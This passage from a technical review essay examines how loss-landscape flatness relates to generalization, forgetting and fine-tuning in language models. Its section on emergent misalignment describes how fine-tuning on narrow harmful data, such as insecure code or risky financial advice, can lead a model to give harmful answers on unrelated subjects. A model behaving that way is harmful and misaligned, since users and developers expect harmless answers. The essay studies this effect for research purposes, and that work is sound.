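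Liu and colleagues also explain why training might favour flat solutions. No model can predict text perfectly, so the gradients stay noisy even at the best solution, and the noise is largest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. They prove that this noise makes SGD with a very small learning rate drift along the set of best solutions towards a lower Hessian trace.

The models in these comparisons differed in more than flatness, and size alone can account for much of a correlation. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that a flatness measure closely related to the trace had a rank correlation of −0.90 with answer quality across nine public models, but only about −0.15 after they controlled for size. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating each small model as a parameter setting of a larger model,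 with duplicated weights. However, most of their tests used inputs from the pre-training distribution, and they left a systematic study of shifted data to future work.

Their theorem about a small transformer does include a shift. In pre-training, the model fills in a hidden bracket in a balanced sequence. The later task is to find the difference between the numbers of left and right brackets in random sequences, which needn't balance. One solution calculates this difference with two hidden units, while others use many random units whose outputs partly cancel. Cancellation raises the trace, so the flattest solution has the useful features. With a new output layer trained on n labelled sequences, it solves the later task perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Here flatness provably selects features that still work after the shift, but only because the useful features are also the ones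 that avoid cancellation. In one of Wen and colleagues' networks, a solution that memorized the training data could be as flat as one that generalized.

### Longer pre-training can make models more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pre-training made models more sensitive to changes in their weights. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then added noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise damaged predictions on the pre-training text more in models that had trained for longer, and the extra damage eventually outweighed the benefit of the longer training.

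Springer and colleagues fine-tuned several checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a public model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on the tuned task than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and it also did worse on reasoning and question-answering tests. They didn't find this decline in models with 7 billion parameters pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

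The two studies may describe different stages of training. A model that is still learning may need increasingly precise weights, as the falling basin volume of Pythia 31M suggests. Once it has nothing left to learn, further training may move it to a flatter solution. Liu and colleagues could reach that later stage only with artificial text.

### Flatness and forgetting

If pre-training ends near a minimum and fine-tuning moves the parameters by Δ, the loss on the pre-training text rises by about

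½‖Δ‖²κ

where κ is the curvature of the pre-training loss in the direction of Δ. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this formula to explain why fine-tuned models lose earlier abilities. It has the same form as the earlier formula for a loss curve that shifts sideways, but here the parameters move and the loss surface stays where it is, so the valley keeps its shape. However, the formula only covers data of a kind the model has already learned. Such data are shifted relative to the fine-tuning set, but not relative to pre-training.

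Watts and colleagues pre-trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM or AdamW, then fine-tuned them on five datasets. In one comparison at the same fine-tuning loss, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by 0.5 for the model pre-trained with AdamW and by 0.1 for the one pre-trained with SAM. SAM also reduced forgetting when the base models had equal pre-training loss, so slower learning can't explain the result. In a model with a billion parameters, using SAM for a short final stage of pre-training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on maths problems. It also reduced by 40% the damage from storing each weight in only four bits.

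Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, but Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept it constant in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Compared with the best result from any schedule that lowered the rate, pre-training loss was 0.071 higher for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.127 higher for one with 8 billion. After fine-tuning, however, the constant-rate models' average test scores were 0.3 and 1.1 points higher, respectively.

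In the smaller model, lowering the learning rate made the trace two to three times as large. The trace correlated at −0.71 with scores after fine-tuning, but with only seven schedules, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The learning rate may also have affected the scores in other ways, as it seems to in image networks.

In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain differences between models of equal loss by their distance from each task's own loss minimum, instead of by flatness. A model's excess loss on a task depends on the square of this distance as well as on the curvature. Their method, also called Nexus, favours updates that help several sources of training text at once, which should bring the minima closer together. In a model with 3 billion parameters, pre-training loss was nearly the same with Nexus (1.602) as with AdamW (1.606), but average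 accuracy on eight tests was 40.3% with Nexus and 37.1% with AdamW. On one set of school maths problems, accuracy was 59% with Nexus and 44% with AdamW.

The measured distances don't fully support this explanation. On a separate collection of OOD text, Nexus reduced the distance from 2.812 to 2.806 and the loss from 1.302 to 1.290. If the curvature and the lowest possible loss stayed the same, that change in distance could lower the loss by at most about 0.006, half the reduction Chen and colleagues observed, so something else must have improved as well. Even so, the accuracy results show that equal pre-training loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on new tasks.

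### The flatness of fine-tuned models

Measuring flatness after fine-tuning comes closer to the original question, because the parameters no longer change. O'Neill and colleagues, of the AI company Baseten, did this for two 8-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned the models on four customer tasks, using 224 combinations of model, task and settings. Some runs updated all the weights, and others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

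For a given model, task and tuning method, validation loss was a useful guide to answer quality on the customer task. Flatness was a weaker guide, and in one group sharper models did better. The results differed on IFEval, a general test of following instructions. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of passes through the data, the trace had a rank correlation of +0.34 with customer-task scores but −0.19 with IFEval scores at a fixed loss. Sharper models had therefore specialized more and kept less of their general ability.

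The correlation with IFEval was stronger, at −0.71, across eight models trained with either the AdamW or Muon optimizer. On all four tasks, the Muon model was flatter than the AdamW model and scored higher on IFEval. But the Muon models were trained with a learning rate about a third of AdamW's, which could by itself have reduced forgetting.

Methods that seek flat solutions during fine-tuning have produced modest gains, mostly on in-distribution test data. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the idea to LoRA. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, its method scored 1.0% higher than ordinary LoRA and 0.5% higher than tuning all the weights of RoBERTa-large.

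Other methods apply to reinforcement learning (RL), where a model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) adjusts the size of each token's update according to the model's confidence, and reports better results than the standard method on logic puzzles, maths and question answering. It measures sharpness by the size of the gradient, and changing the updates can affect learning in other ways, so the gains may not come from a flatter final solution. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to RL with automatically checked answers, to stop RL from concentrating the model's probability on too few answers. This problem is also called "sharpening", but it is different from sharpness of the loss.

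Reinforcement learning often preserves a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers written in advance. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found this across several datasets, model families and sizes. Flatness could be part of the reason, but no published study appears to have compared the flatness of models tuned in these two ways with their OOD performance.

Existing explanations for the differences between RL and supervised tuning concern the models' outputs and training data. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), the KL divergence between the tuned and original models on the new task predicts forgetting under both methods, and RL reaches the same performance with a smaller divergence. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found conflicting evidence, since its RL model retained more despite a larger divergence. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes,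 SFT Memorizes"* (2026) emphasizes the training data. It found that RL and supervised tuning led to similar mathematical ability when they used the same number of questions. In its simplified theory, supervised tuning also generalizes to new prompts if the problem-solving methods those prompts require were common enough in training.

### When harmful behaviour generalizes

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. At least two solutions fit the financial data: a narrow one that gives bad advice only about finance, and a general one that gives harmful answers on any subject.

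*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who found the general solution much easier to reach, based on measures of efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how small a parameter change a solution needs, and stability is how well it withstands perturbations.

This comparison tests the link between stability and OOD behaviour, because the unrelated questions fall outside the training distribution. The more stable solution extends the trained behaviour to them. It generalizes better in that narrow sense, but it does worse by the developer's standard, which is that the model remain harmless on other subjects. As with the colour and shape solutions, the training data don't determine which standard applies.

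As in the linear model of shape and colour, training could favour the general solution even if both solutions were equally flat and shared a basin. Suppose the parameter g makes every answer more harmful, while s has a weaker effect and only on financial questions, so the training loss is (g + 0.3s − 1)². The general solution (g = 1, s = 0) has a norm of 1, while the narrow one (g = 0, s = 3.33) has a norm of 3.33. If a stability test adds noise in proportion to the norm, the narrow solution will look less stable simply because its update is larger.

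In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules to find a narrow solution when fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. None produced a clearly less harmful model at a similar or lower training loss, so narrow solutions may be hard to reach by ordinary training. However, they used only LoRA and one combination of model and data, and they didn't compare the solutions' flatness.

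The cause of emergent misalignment is still contested, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small features of the data can change the result. A few harmless examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. To compare stability, the narrow and general training data therefore need to match in such details. EleutherAI found that misaligned models changed slightly less under noise than aligned ones. This is consistent with a stable general solution, but EleutherAI didn't compare general and narrow misalignment.

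### Noise as a substitute for volume

Few researchers measure volume in language models of this size, and even the trace is hard to estimate. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting the results of fine-tuning, rejects trace estimates as too unstable and computationally demanding, and uses the average rise in loss under random noise instead.

For small noise, this average has the same weakness as the trace, because two solutions can have equal values but very different volumes. Suppose one solution of a model with 7 billion parameters has a curvature of 1 in every direction, and another has 1.9 in half of the directions and 0.1 in the rest. Small random noise raises the loss by the same amount on average for both, but the second has a quadratic basin with about 1.3 billion orders of magnitude more volume. Robustness to noise can therefore suggest a lower limit on volume, but it can't reliably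 rank two models by volume.

A model can also withstand random noise well and still lose abilities when fine-tuning moves its weights the same distance in a different direction. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compared directions in Qwen2.5-7B. The model kept its abilities much better when its weights moved in most random directions than when they moved in the worst direction. The direction of fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data behaved much like a random one, but the low-loss region was narrower when the fine-tuning data came from a different distribution.
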